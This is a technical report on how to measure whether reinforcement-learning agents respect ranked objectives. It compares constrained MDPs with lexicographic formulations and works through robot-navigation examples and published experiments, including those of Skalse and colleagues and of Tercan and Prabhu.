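# Measuring whether constrained agents respect priority orderings

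## Ranked objectives and what it means to respect them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Many tasks have more than one objective, and some objectives often matter more than others. For example, a delivery robot should be quick, but avoiding collisions with people comes first. A priority ordering ranks the objectives so that the agent pursues a lower one only as far as the higher ones allow. Researchers have designed many methods for training agents to follow such orderings. To judge a method, they have to measure whether the trained agent respects the ordering, but papers define "respect" differently and therefore measure different things.

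The running example in this report comes from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. A simulated robot has to drive to a marked goal on a flat floor, and when it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. Circles on the floor mark hazards that the robot should stay out of. An episode, or one run of the task, lasts 1,000 steps. At each step the robot reads its sensors and picks an action, using a rule called its policy. It earns reward for approaching and reaching goals. The total reward over an episode is the return, which researchers usually average over many episodes. A separate signal, the cost, is 1 for each step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise.

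A designer could instead include the cost in the reward as a fixed penalty. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot drives through the hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

### A limit and a strict ranking

The usual way to keep the two signals apart is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

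$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $J_r$ its expected return, $J_c$ its expected total cost per episode, and $d$ the cost limit, the largest $J_c$ the designer permits. Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$, which allows a robot to spend, on average, 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

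*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) defines both totals with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which shrinks the weight of each later step. This helps with proofs but changes what the limit means. At $\gamma = 0.99$, twenty unsafe steps add up to a discounted cost of about 18 at the very start of a 1,000-step episode, but only about 0.001 at the very end. The worked figures below are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

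A lexicographic optimum involves no limit. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and look at the second only to break ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by repeated filtering (with a small tolerance at each stage, in the full definition). Start with every possible policy and keep those that do best on the first objective. Among the survivors, keep those that do best on the second, and continue down the list. For a robot whose cost ranks above its return:

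$$\Pi_1 = \arg\min_{\pi} J_c(\pi), \qquad \Pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} J_r(\pi)$$

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent with ranked objectives. The agent chooses actions first to minimize expected violations of its norms, then by a criterion about norms it has overridden, and finally to maximize reward.

Both formulas express a priority ordering, since in each the return matters only among policies that already meet the cost requirement. Skalse and colleagues nonetheless call the two problems "qualitatively different". Suppose, for example, that the robot could go from 20 unsafe steps per episode to none by giving up almost half its return. Under a limit of 25 it has no reason to do so, because 20 is already within the limit. Under the strict ranking it must give up that return, and would have to even if the reduction were only half a step.

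The two problems coincide only when $d$ equals the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach, because the policies within the limit are then exactly those that survive the first filter. If $d$ is lower, no policy qualifies, and if it is higher, the robot may take more unsafe steps than necessary. Designers seldom know this lowest value. Skalse and colleagues therefore argue for the strict ranking on practical grounds, since someone may want a policy that is as safe as possible without knowing how safe the environment lets it be.

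Ray and colleagues argue for the limit because they think a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. The limit marks that point. The experiments of Skalse and colleagues give this argument some support. In a cart-balancing task, two of their lexicographic algorithms reduced cost more than the other safe methods but earned less reward. In a grid world, a third lexicographic algorithm was the safest of those tested but collected no reward. The disagreement is about whether anyone can name the saturation point in advance. That seems easy enough for scuffed furniture, but an allowance of 25 injuries to people per episode would be absurd.

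*CONCUR* (2026) makes the same distinction between constrained and lexicographic learning, but *LPPG-RL* (2025), a lexicographic method, enforces its ranking through constraints, as do the policy-gradient algorithms of Skalse and colleagues. Readers can tell which problem a method solves by checking where its threshold comes from, rather than relying on its label. The designer of a CMDP chooses the threshold by hand, while the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues set it to the value that training has already reached on the higher objective, minus a small tolerance.

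### Four readings of "satisfied"

$J_c$ is an average, so two policies can both average 20 unsafe steps per episode and behave very differently. In an invented example with 1,000-step episodes and $d = 25$, policy A spends 20 steps in hazards in every episode and has a return of 20. Policy B has no unsafe steps in 98% of episodes but is stuck in a hazard for all 1,000 steps in the other 2%, so it also averages 20, and its return is 22. Policy C takes a longer route, never enters a hazard, and has a return of 12.

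| Requirement | Policy A (return 20) | Policy B (return 22) | Policy C (return 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode at most 25 | Pass (20) | Pass (20) | Pass (0) |
| At most 1% of episodes with cost above 25 | Pass (0%) | Fail (2%) | Pass (0%) |
| At every step, at most a 2.5% chance of being unsafe | Depends on timing | Pass (2%) | Pass (0%) |
| No unsafe step, ever | Fail | Fail | Pass |

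The CMDP as written above limits cost **on average over episodes**. If these three policies were the only ones available, the CMDP would select B, which has the highest return within the limit, and the strict ranking would select C. A and B have the same expected cost, so any method that uses only expected values will prefer B to A, whatever weight it puts on cost. An owner who would rather have twenty small intrusions in every episode than a rare disaster needs a different kind of rule. A policy can also exceed 25 unsafe steps in most episodes and still meet the limit, since 26 unsafe steps in 96% of episodes and none in the rest gives an average of 24.96.

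**With high probability in each episode.** Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set a limit on expected cost beside a requirement of this form:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the robot stays in the safe set for the whole episode}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

They note that the two are not equivalent, and under the 1% rule in the table, neither implies the other. Policy B passes on average but fails the rule. A policy with 25 unsafe steps in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the remaining 1% passes the rule, but its average cost is 34.75.

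The ranking also depends on what counts as a bad episode. In the table, an episode is bad if its cost exceeds 25, and A does better than B. In the formula of Mestres and colleagues, an episode is bad if it has even one unsafe step. With $\delta$ at 5%, B would then pass because only 2% of its episodes are bad, while A would fail because all of its episodes are. Two evaluators could therefore both report testing for safety "with high probability" and rank these policies in opposite orders.

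*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of any unsafe step in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who wants at most 1% of episodes to contain an unsafe step can therefore limit the average to 0.01 per episode. This limit guarantees the target but also rules out some policies that meet it. For example, a policy that takes 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 200 meets the 1% target, but it averages 5 unsafe steps per episode, which is 500 times the limit. An average limit of 25 doesn't restrict the probability, because no probability exceeds 1.

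The **every-step** reading requires the expected cost to stay under a threshold at each step of the episode separately. With a threshold of 2.5%, Policy B passes because on any given step it is in a hazard in 2% of episodes. Policy A also passes if its 20 unsafe steps fall at random over the 1,000. But if a hazard lies across the starting position and A always drives through it in the first 20 steps, the chance of being in a hazard at those steps is 100% and A fails. The result therefore depends on when the danger occurs, but not on whether it is concentrated in a few episodes. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that a high chance of being safe, averaged over all the steps, is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole episode. Policies A and B both average 98%, yet none of A's episodes are entirely clean, compared with 98% of B's.

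**If no violation is ever allowed**, only C passes. A softer version allows a budget, so that total cost must stay within 25 in every episode. A passes this version, but B does not. Wachi and colleagues explain how to turn such a budget into a rule that applies at every step. Each episode starts with a balance of 25, and the cost of each step is subtracted from it. The episode stays within budget exactly when the balance never goes below zero.

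"Ever" also doesn't specify when the constraint begins to apply. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires it to hold during training as well, while Skalse and colleagues guarantee only that the final policy is safe. Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter formulations usually lead to lower reward, as C's return of 12 illustrates.

### How Lagrangian methods and CPO handle the limit

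Most of the published comparisons involve two approaches to the CMDP. Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a penalty whose weight, the multiplier $\lambda$, changes during training:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, (J_c(\pi) - d)$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. The algorithm runs some episodes and adjusts the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then subtracts the limit from the average cost, multiplies the difference by a learning rate, and adds the result to $\lambda$, never letting $\lambda$ drop below zero. If the robot averages 60 unsafe steps against a limit of 25 and the learning rate is 0.01, $\lambda$ goes up by 0.35. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that at any one moment the agent faces an ordinary problem with a single combined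 reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation.

The multiplier $\lambda$ can fall to zero, at which point cost no longer affects training. Policies A, B and C all have an average cost below 25, so $\lambda$ would shrink to zero under any of them, and a Lagrangian method choosing among the three would settle on B. Changes in $\lambda$ also lag behind the robot's behaviour. It keeps rising for as long as cost exceeds the limit, so by the time cost is back within the limit, $\lambda$ may be high enough to make the robot overcautious, and it then takes a while to come down. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these swings as a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier. One remedy is to adjust $\lambda$ with a proportional-integral-derivative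 (PID) controller, a tool from engineering that responds to the size and trend of the excess as well as its accumulated total. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are named after the standard training algorithms they use, proximal policy optimisation and trust region policy optimisation.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to respect the limit at every update. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it looks for a new one that solves

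$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[A_r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The advantage $A_r$ is the amount by which an action's result exceeds the current policy's usual result in the same situation, and $A_c$ is the same quantity for cost. The first condition therefore limits the *predicted* cost of the new policy. The second keeps the new policy close to the current one, where $\bar{D}_{KL}$ measures how much their action probabilities differ and $\delta$ now stands for the size of the step. The second condition is needed because the predictions come from episodes run under the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these predictions match the true objective in value and slope at the current policy, so they are good approximations only near it.

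Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. They call this "near-constraint satisfaction", and "near" can cover a good deal. With a discount of 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, both ordinary settings, the allowance on top of $d$ is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Discounted 0-or-1 costs cannot add up to more than 100 at that discount, so with $d = 25$ the bound rules out nothing once $\epsilon$ passes roughly 0.05.

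The practical algorithm approximates even this update. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety-Gymnasium* that its approximations occasionally lead to inappropriate policy changes. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no safety guarantee for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian during or after training.

### Where an ordering can fail

Suppose a robot behaves like policy B and its owner is unhappy. The owner may have written a limit on the average while meaning a limit on bad episodes, in which case training met the written rule and the fault is in the specification. Or the owner may have written the 1% rule, but training never found a policy that satisfied it. Or the policy may have kept bad episodes under 1% in training, but gets stuck in 2% of episodes in the building where it now works. The cost log from that building looks the same in all three cases, although each needs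 a different fix.

The simplest way for a specification to fail is to leave something out. In one of the tasks that Ray and colleagues built, a vase stands among the hazards, but the cost function doesn't penalize hitting it. They did this on purpose, but a designer who forgot about the vase would write the same cost function, and a robot could smash the vase in every episode and still have a cost of zero. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints only move the problem of stating what people want from the reward to the cost. They conjecture in reply that a rule such as not striking humans carries over from task to task, and so may be easier to learn from human data.

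A reward formula can also misstate the ranking it is meant to express. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a system to generate scientific ideas and scores them on nine yes-or-no items, five primary and four secondary, with a reward that it calls lexicographic. By the printed formula, an idea that meets at least four primary items scores the number of primary items it meets, and any other idea scores the total number of items it meets. An idea that meets all five primary items therefore gets 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary items gets 7. The stated purpose of the second rule is to give a denser signal early in training, and the code may differ from the printed formula. But an agent that perfectly optimised the formula as printed would violate the priority ordering.

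Even when the specification is sound, training can optimise something else. In the experiments in *RECREG* (2026), the Lagrangian methods cap the multiplier at 100. Such caps help keep training stable, but they also bound the weight on the constraint. If breaking the limit brings in more than 100 units of reward per unit of cost, the penalty will never outweigh the gain, however long training continues. Whether the cap matters in practice depends on the scale of the rewards. Training may also fail to bring cost under the limit. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian baselines ran persistently above the cost limit, and standard CPO stayed close to it or above. The comparison is meant to support a rival method, so there is reason for some caution about how well the baselines were tuned.

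Skalse and colleagues report a result that is harder to classify. They trained agents to drive a car through a busy junction, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm learned to collect more reward but still collided about as often as an agent acting at random. Skalse and colleagues describe their lexicographic algorithms as failing gracefully, because they went on to improve the second objective when the first proved too difficult. That description is generous, since the agents learned to cross the junction without learning to avoid other cars. A chart of their reward would show steady progress despite the collisions.

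Even when the specification is correct and a policy satisfies it in training, the policy may violate the limit in other environments. Ray and colleagues propose testing this by training an agent in one environment, then moving it to another with the same safety requirements but a different task. For example, the agent might first learn to reach goals, then to push boxes among the same hazards. As it learns the new task, it may lose what it had learned about the hazards.

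## Telling a ranking from a large weight, in theory and in small experiments

On paper, a strict ranking gives evaluators something exact to measure. Number the objectives from 1, the most important, to $m$, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$, with costs counted as negative reward. Written out in full, the filtering definition of Skalse and colleagues starts from the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies:

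$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} \;:\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i \Big\}$$

The policies that pass the last filter are *lexicographically ε-optimal*. The tolerance $\epsilon_i$ is how far a policy can fall short on objective $i$ and still pass. If every tolerance is zero, only the lexicographic optima remain.

### Shortfall at each level

The definition implies a measure. At each level, take the best value that any surviving policy can reach and subtract the value the agent reached:

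$$s_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi)$$

When cost ranks above return with no tolerance, Policy C from the previous section's robot example has a shortfall of 0 at both levels. It never enters a hazard and has a return of 12. Policy A averages 20 unsafe steps and has a return of 20, so its shortfalls are 20 on cost and −8 on return. Policy B's are 20 and −10. A negative shortfall at the lower level means that the agent collected more there than the ranking allows, by doing worse at the level above. A policy with 20 unsafe steps and a return of 9 would have shortfalls of 20 and 3. It would be worse than Policy C on both cost and return, which suggests poor learning rather than reversed priorities.

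These numbers depend heavily on the tolerance. If the designer tolerates 20 unsafe steps, all three policies pass the first filter, the best return becomes 22, and C has a shortfall of 10. A shortfall therefore means little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

The larger difficulty is that evaluators seldom know the best attainable value. *LPPG-RL* calls direct computation of the filtered sets "generally intractable", especially when actions are continuous, as with a robot's motors. An evaluator can substitute the best score any trained agent has reached, but if training missed the best policy, this understates the shortfall at the top level. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for an agent that may be unable to meet all its requirements at once. One could add the requirements one at a time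 until training fails, but it is very hard to tell whether a problem has no solution or just takes a long time to learn.

In very small problems, the best value is known by construction. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of $K$ options, and its picks don't affect what it can do later. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) sets up bandits with three ranked objectives. Three options tie for best on the first objective, two of those also tie on the second, and only the third objective separates the last two, so an agent needs all three objectives to reliably identify the right option. The paper measures regret, the total shortfall over all picks so far, separately for each objective. For both of its algorithms, regret grew more slowly than the number of picks on all three objectives, so the average shortfall per pick kept falling. This is about the clearest evidence one could get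 that an agent respects a ranking, but the setting involves no navigation, planning or delayed consequences.

### Why one environment cannot settle the question

Suppose an agent has no shortfall at any level. It may still be following a weighted sum, with a large weight on the top objective, instead of a ranking. Take an agent that has to choose between two policies:

| | Top objective | Second objective |
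|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1.00 | 0 |
| Policy Y | 0.99 | 5 |

A strict ranking selects X, and so does a weighted sum if the weight $w$ is large enough, since $1.00w > 0.99w + 5$ whenever $w > 500$. The same argument works in any problem with finitely many states and actions, because only finitely many policies need comparing. If the weight exceeds the largest possible gain on the second objective divided by the smallest possible loss on the first, the weighted sum makes the same choice as the ranking. Observing the two agents in that one environment therefore cannot distinguish them.

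If the second reward becomes ten times larger, Y scores 50 on it. A strict ranking still selects X, but a weighted agent does so only if its weight exceeds 5,000. An agent with a weight of 1,000 preferred X by 1,000 to 995 before the change and now prefers Y by 1,040 to 1,000.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, supply the theory behind this. They build on a 1954 theorem by Hausner about preferences between gambles. The usual axioms of rational choice include continuity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. Hausner showed that someone who satisfies the other axioms but not continuity acts as if comparing lists of numbers in order of priority. He also showed how far those numbers can change without changing any preference. With two objectives $u_1$ and $u_2$, the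 permitted changes are

$$u_1' = a\,u_1 + b_1, \qquad u_2' = c\,u_1 + d\,u_2 + b_2, \qquad a, d > 0$$

Multiplying the second reward by ten is the case $d = 10$. The formula also allows adding any multiple of the top objective, positive or negative, to the second one, which suggests a less obvious test. If we subtract 600 times the top score from the second reward, a strict ranking still selects X. The agent with a weight of 1,000 switches to Y, because its effective weight drops to 400, below the 500 it needs to select X.

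Continuity suggests a test based on risk. Shakerinava and colleagues describe an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe option. Suppose a risky option adds 5 on the second objective but has a probability $p$ of reducing the top score from 1 to 0, while the safe option keeps the top score and adds nothing. An agent with a weight of 1,000 refuses the risky option when $p$ is above 0.5% and accepts it when $p$ is below. An agent with a strict ranking refuses at every $p$ above zero. An evaluator can lower $p$ until the agent accepts, then estimate its weight from the point where it switches.

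If the agent never accepts, the evaluator learns only that the weight exceeds a certain size. A strict ranking would make the agent refuse a risk of one in a million, but so would any weight above five million. If the agent has to learn $p$ from experience and the risk is very small, it may never have seen the disaster. It may then estimate the probability at zero and accept, even if its program ranks the objectives strictly, so a failed test could come from too little data rather than the wrong priorities.

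### Scaling, swapping and removing the conflict

Scaling up the lower reward exposes an agent that uses a finite weight, but other agents can also appear to follow a ranking. An agent may ignore the lower objective entirely, or it may have learned X because X is easy to learn. Two more tests help identify these agents. One swaps the ranks so that the second objective comes first. The other removes the conflict, for instance by raising Y's top score to 1.00, so that the agent can do best on both objectives at once. The table gives the policy each kind of agent would choose.

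| Agent | Original problem | Second reward × 10 | Ranks swapped | Conflict removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | X | X | Y | Y |
| Weight of 1,000 on whichever objective is on top | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Ranking with a tolerance of 0.02 on the top objective | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Ignores everything below the top | X | X | Y | Either |
| Learns X whatever the rewards are | X | X | X | X |

Only the scaling test separates the strict ranking from the weight of 1,000, and only removing the conflict separates the strict ranking from an agent that ignores the lower objective. The row with a tolerance shows that a single choice can be misleading. This agent gives up 0.01 of the top objective because its designer allowed it to, and it would do so for any gain on the second objective, however small. An agent with a weight of 100 also picks Y in the original problem. Dividing the second reward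 by ten separates the two, because the weighted agent switches to X while the tolerant ranking stays with Y.

An example of the rank swap comes from outside reinforcement learning. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) evolves candidate solutions against four ranked objectives and treats one candidate as better only if it wins by a margin, typically 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the objectives have a fairly natural order and the other two do not, so the experiments try two orderings. This addresses the practical doubt about which ordering to choose, and it also shows whether the ordering affects the result. If both orderings produce the same solutions, either the objectives never conflicted or the method does not use the ranking.

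Checking cases where the priorities don't conflict can reveal faults in a reward formula before any training. For example, under the printed formula in *EvoIdeator*, an idea that meets all nine criteria scores 5, the same as one that meets the five primary criteria and none of the four secondary ones. A lexicographic ranking would place the first idea higher, but an agent that maximised this reward would have no reason to meet the secondary criteria once it had met the primary ones.

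### Changing the reward and changing the temptation

Multiplying a reward by ten can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent is still learning, because a trained policy contains no reward formula. For the scaling test described above, researchers therefore have to train new agents under the new reward. The test shows whether the training method still produces agents that respect the ordering when the lower objective becomes more attractive.

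To test a fixed policy, an evaluator has to change the environment instead, so that violating the constraint gains more. For the robot from the previous section, the evaluator could place a goal behind a wide band of hazards. If the safe route takes 300 steps and the route through the hazards takes 30, the robot has much more to gain by cutting through than it had in training. If it does cut through, its training may have given too little weight to cost, or the robot may have misjudged the band because it had never seen one that wide. Taking the safe route is ambiguous too, because the policy may never have learned how much time the shortcut saves, in which case the larger gain didn't test its priorities.

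These experiments answer different questions, so neither can replace the other. A method may produce agents that, on average, respect the priority ordering at every reward scale, while one particular agent still cuts through hazards. Even if one agent passes every test an evaluator can devise to make it break the ordering, that is weak evidence about the next agent trained by the same method. Retraining also requires several runs for each condition, because agents trained in the same way can differ a good deal from run to run.

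### The experiments of Skalse and colleagues

The algorithms of Skalse and colleagues fall into two families, and the weight argument applies differently to each. The value-based family keeps a separate estimate, for each objective, of how much reward each action will eventually bring. To choose an action, it keeps those within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best on the first objective, then filters the remaining actions on the second, and so on. The first filter doesn't use the second reward, so increasing that reward cannot restore an action the filter has removed. The estimates themselves may still be inaccurate.

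The policy-based family updates the policy directly and protects the higher objectives with Lagrange multipliers. Skalse and colleagues point out that each update amounts to following a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that change during training. In this family, the ranking is therefore a large weight, but one that can keep rising for as long as a higher objective falls short. If the second reward were ten times larger, the multiplier would have to rise roughly ten times as high. Skalse and colleagues don't rescale the second reward in their experiments, so the results don't show whether the multiplier would get that high before training ends.

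The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates are noisy. If two actions are equally safe but one looks slightly worse by chance, a filter with no tolerance discards it, perhaps along with most of the reward. The convergence proof for the value-based family requires $\tau$ to be above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, and Skalse and colleagues concede that nobody can generally determine that bound in advance. For a tolerance of any size they prove something weaker. In the long run, the shortfall on each of the first two objectives is at most

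$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The division reflects the fact that the agent can use up the tolerance again at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a total shortfall of 1. The guarantee doesn't extend to a third objective. An action that slips through the first filter because of the tolerance could have any value at all on the third, and Skalse and colleagues say that no claim about lower levels is possible without further assumptions.

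The convergence proof also requires the agent to try every action, including unsafe ones, in every state infinitely often. This is consistent with the paper's claim of safety for the final policy only.

Their main experiment compares three lexicographic algorithms with three constrained ones, running each algorithm ten times in each of three environments. Of the lexicographic algorithms, LDQN is value-based and uses a neural network, while LA2C and LPPO are policy-based. Of the constrained algorithms, RCPO had to keep average cost under a limit, AproPO had to keep both average reward and average cost within set ranges, and VaR_AC had to keep cost under the limit with a probability of at least 95%. The limit was 10 in the cart-balancing task, 5 in the grid world and 1 at the road junction. The lexicographic algorithms had no limit and minimised cost before anything else.

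The charts give average reward and average cost for all of the algorithms, so they show which agents had lower costs but not which ones met their own objectives. Average cost is a fair measure for the lexicographic algorithms, but it doesn't show whether VaR_AC met its 95% target, and an RCPO agent that averages a cost of 9 against a limit of 10 has met its constraint. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms aim at slightly different policies and consider them similar enough to compare.

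In the cart-balancing task, every method except VaR_AC learned a fairly safe policy. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as standard algorithms that ignore cost, followed by RCPO and AproPO. LA2C and LPPO reduced cost the most and earned the least reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the low reward to this caution, but their appendix notes that a policy in this environment can earn high reward without ever leaving the safe region. The lowest attainable cost is therefore zero, and an agent that strictly ranked safety first could still earn plenty of reward, so safety alone doesn't explain why LA2C and LPPO earned so little. They were good at staying inside the safe region and fell short mainly on the second priority, reward. Drawings of the learned policies show that LDQN sometimes strayed outside the region, which is a failure on the first priority, safety.

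The grid world is harder to interpret. At every step, the agent has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. LDQN, the algorithm from the previous section that was safest but collected no reward, stays near the starting square in the drawings. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about equally safe. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, VaR_AC a fairly high amount and RCPO little. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward. LDQN may have failed to learn, or it may have followed the ranking exactly. If every route to the goal passes close enough to an unsafe square for a random move to land on it, then every route has some expected cost, and an agent that follows a strict ranking would stay away. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing the lowest attainable cost and the best return available at that cost.

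At the road junction, all the algorithms collided about as often as a random agent, and LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward of the constrained methods. This comparison is a weak test of the constraint because each collision had a cost of 1 and the limit was also 1. If an episode ends at the first collision, no agent could exceed that limit.

Two smaller studies in the appendix use the cart-balancing task to test design choices. In the first, LDQN's performance changed gradually as its tolerance was varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In the main experiment, the tolerance was 0.1% of the best estimated value in the cart task and 5% in the other two environments. In the second study, versions of LA2C and LPPO ended up with similar costs, including those that optimised the objectives one after another instead of together. These results make it less likely that the main findings depend on one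 favourable setting, at least in the cart task.

### Where thresholds go wrong

Tercan and Prabhu study a looser kind of ranking, in which every objective except the last has a threshold, and all values that meet the threshold count as equal. For example, a driver who has to arrive within 30 minutes doesn't care whether the trip takes 20 or 25. Sometimes no weight can reproduce such a ranking, even in a single environment. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 5 and 4, and 0 and 10 on two objectives, and the threshold on the first is 5. The ranking selects the middle policy. If the first score is multiplied by a weight and added to the second, the middle policy beats the first policy only if the weight is below 0.8, and beats the last only if the weight is above 1.2, so no weight selects it. This assumes that the agent has to commit to one policy. By tossing a coin between the other two,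 it would average 5 and 5, which is better. Tercan and Prabhu also note that suitable weights may not exist.

Most earlier methods for thresholded rankings are versions of thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ), which dates from 1998 and filters actions by their estimated values. Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2011 that TLQ fails when the top objective gives rewards along the way, because the agent doesn't account for what it has already received. Tercan and Prabhu describe another failure in an ordinary task, where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way.

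In their maze, the direct route to the goal takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while the detour takes four steps and avoids it. The agent gets a reward only at the goal, and each step of delay shrinks that reward by the discount factor. If the threshold equals the full reward, only the final step into the goal meets it. Everywhere else the agent is still trying to satisfy the top objective, so it ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action appears to meet the threshold because the agent can always go to the goal later, so it never has to go.

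Replacing the threshold with a tolerance doesn't help. With a goal worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the first step of the detour is worth about 0.02 less than the first step of the direct route, so the tolerance must be at least that large to allow the detour. In the square beside the goal, bumping into the wall is worth only 0.01 less than stepping into the goal, because the agent can still step in afterwards. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore permits the bump every time, and because the wall isn't a bad tile, the second objective gives the agent no reason to stop. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that a single tolerance can work in this maze only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose values near 1.

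An agent in that position avoids every bad tile but may never reach the goal, because a series of individually permitted steps can sacrifice its first objective for its second. The bound of Skalse and colleagues is consistent with this, since a tolerance of 0.02 at this discount factor allows a total shortfall of 2, twice the value of the goal. Reducing the tolerance below 0.01 makes the agent reach the goal reliably, but it then takes the direct route across the bad tile. Discounting rewards reaching the goal quickly, so the detour lowers the agent's return on its first objective.

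Tercan and Prabhu tried several repairs within TLQ. One made the agent learn from the actions it actually took instead of the best available ones, and its policy oscillated constantly. They then turned to the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly. At each update, it finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and computes the gradient, the change to the policy that would improve that objective fastest. If this change would harm a more important objective, the algorithm alters its direction until it points at least slightly towards improving that objective too. A parameter $\Delta$ sets how far it must point that way. With $\Delta = 0$, the change only has to be neutral for the more important objective. Tercan and Prabhu argue that this isn't enough, because updates have a finite size and a step that starts in a neutral direction can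 still make that objective worse.

They tested the algorithm in two mazes, with ten training runs in each, and counted a run as successful if its final policy succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes. When avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of the 10 runs succeeded. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad tiles second, the case where TLQ fails, 4 of the 10 did. The approach can therefore work where TLQ fails, but not reliably enough for anyone to depend on a single training run.

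These success rates are also weaker evidence about priorities than they seem, because an episode in the second maze succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal *and* avoids every bad tile. An agent that always reached the goal but crossed a bad tile would have respected the ranking and fallen short only on the second objective, yet it would count as a failure just like an agent that never reached the goal. Tercan and Prabhu also plot each objective separately for one successful run in each maze, and these curves are more informative. In the first maze, the top objective improved quickly while the second got worse, and the second recovered once the agent had learned the first, as one would expect from a ranking. In the second maze, success at reaching the goal dipped while the agent was learning to avoid bad tiles, which Tercan and Prabhu attribute to the agent trying out policies that do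 nothing. Their proof that higher-priority objectives never decline assumes smooth, concave objectives and small enough steps, and a neural network policy does not generally satisfy those assumptions.

### Three or more ranked objectives

A ranking with more levels can break in more places, and results often don't show where it broke. Skalse and colleagues ran their algorithms on randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states and a growing number of rewards, using 30 problems for each setting. Learning time, measured as how long the average rewards took to settle, grew more slowly than the number of rewards. But rewards can settle at values that violate the ranking, so the experiment is evidence about computing time rather than about whether the algorithms respected the priorities.

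Tercan and Prabhu used a task with six objectives. The agent walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right five times, and ends at one of 32 fruits, each with its own amounts of six nutrients. TLQ failed to find the optimal fruit under the thresholds and ranking. The projection algorithm also failed with $\Delta = 0$, but it found the fruit when $\Delta$ had the right value. Its performance was sensitive to $\Delta$, and the results average only three runs. Every fruit's nutrient values are available, so an evaluator could compute the shortfall at all six levels. The paper instead reports the probability of reaching the desired fruit, which does not distinguish a near miss on the sixth nutrient from a complete miss on the first.

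*LPPG-RL* returns to the neutral condition, $\Delta = 0$, but handles its weaknesses differently. At each update, the algorithm draws a random number $N$ and works only on the top $N$ objectives. With three objectives, about a third of the updates work on the first one alone, which helps it recover if its performance has slipped. According to the paper, the algorithm outperformed both the projection algorithm of Tercan and Prabhu and the LPPO algorithm of Skalse and colleagues in a two-dimensional navigation task. The fruit task and the navigation task differ too much to settle whether the neutral condition is good enough. Comparing both methods on the same task and reporting the shortfall at each level would be more useful.

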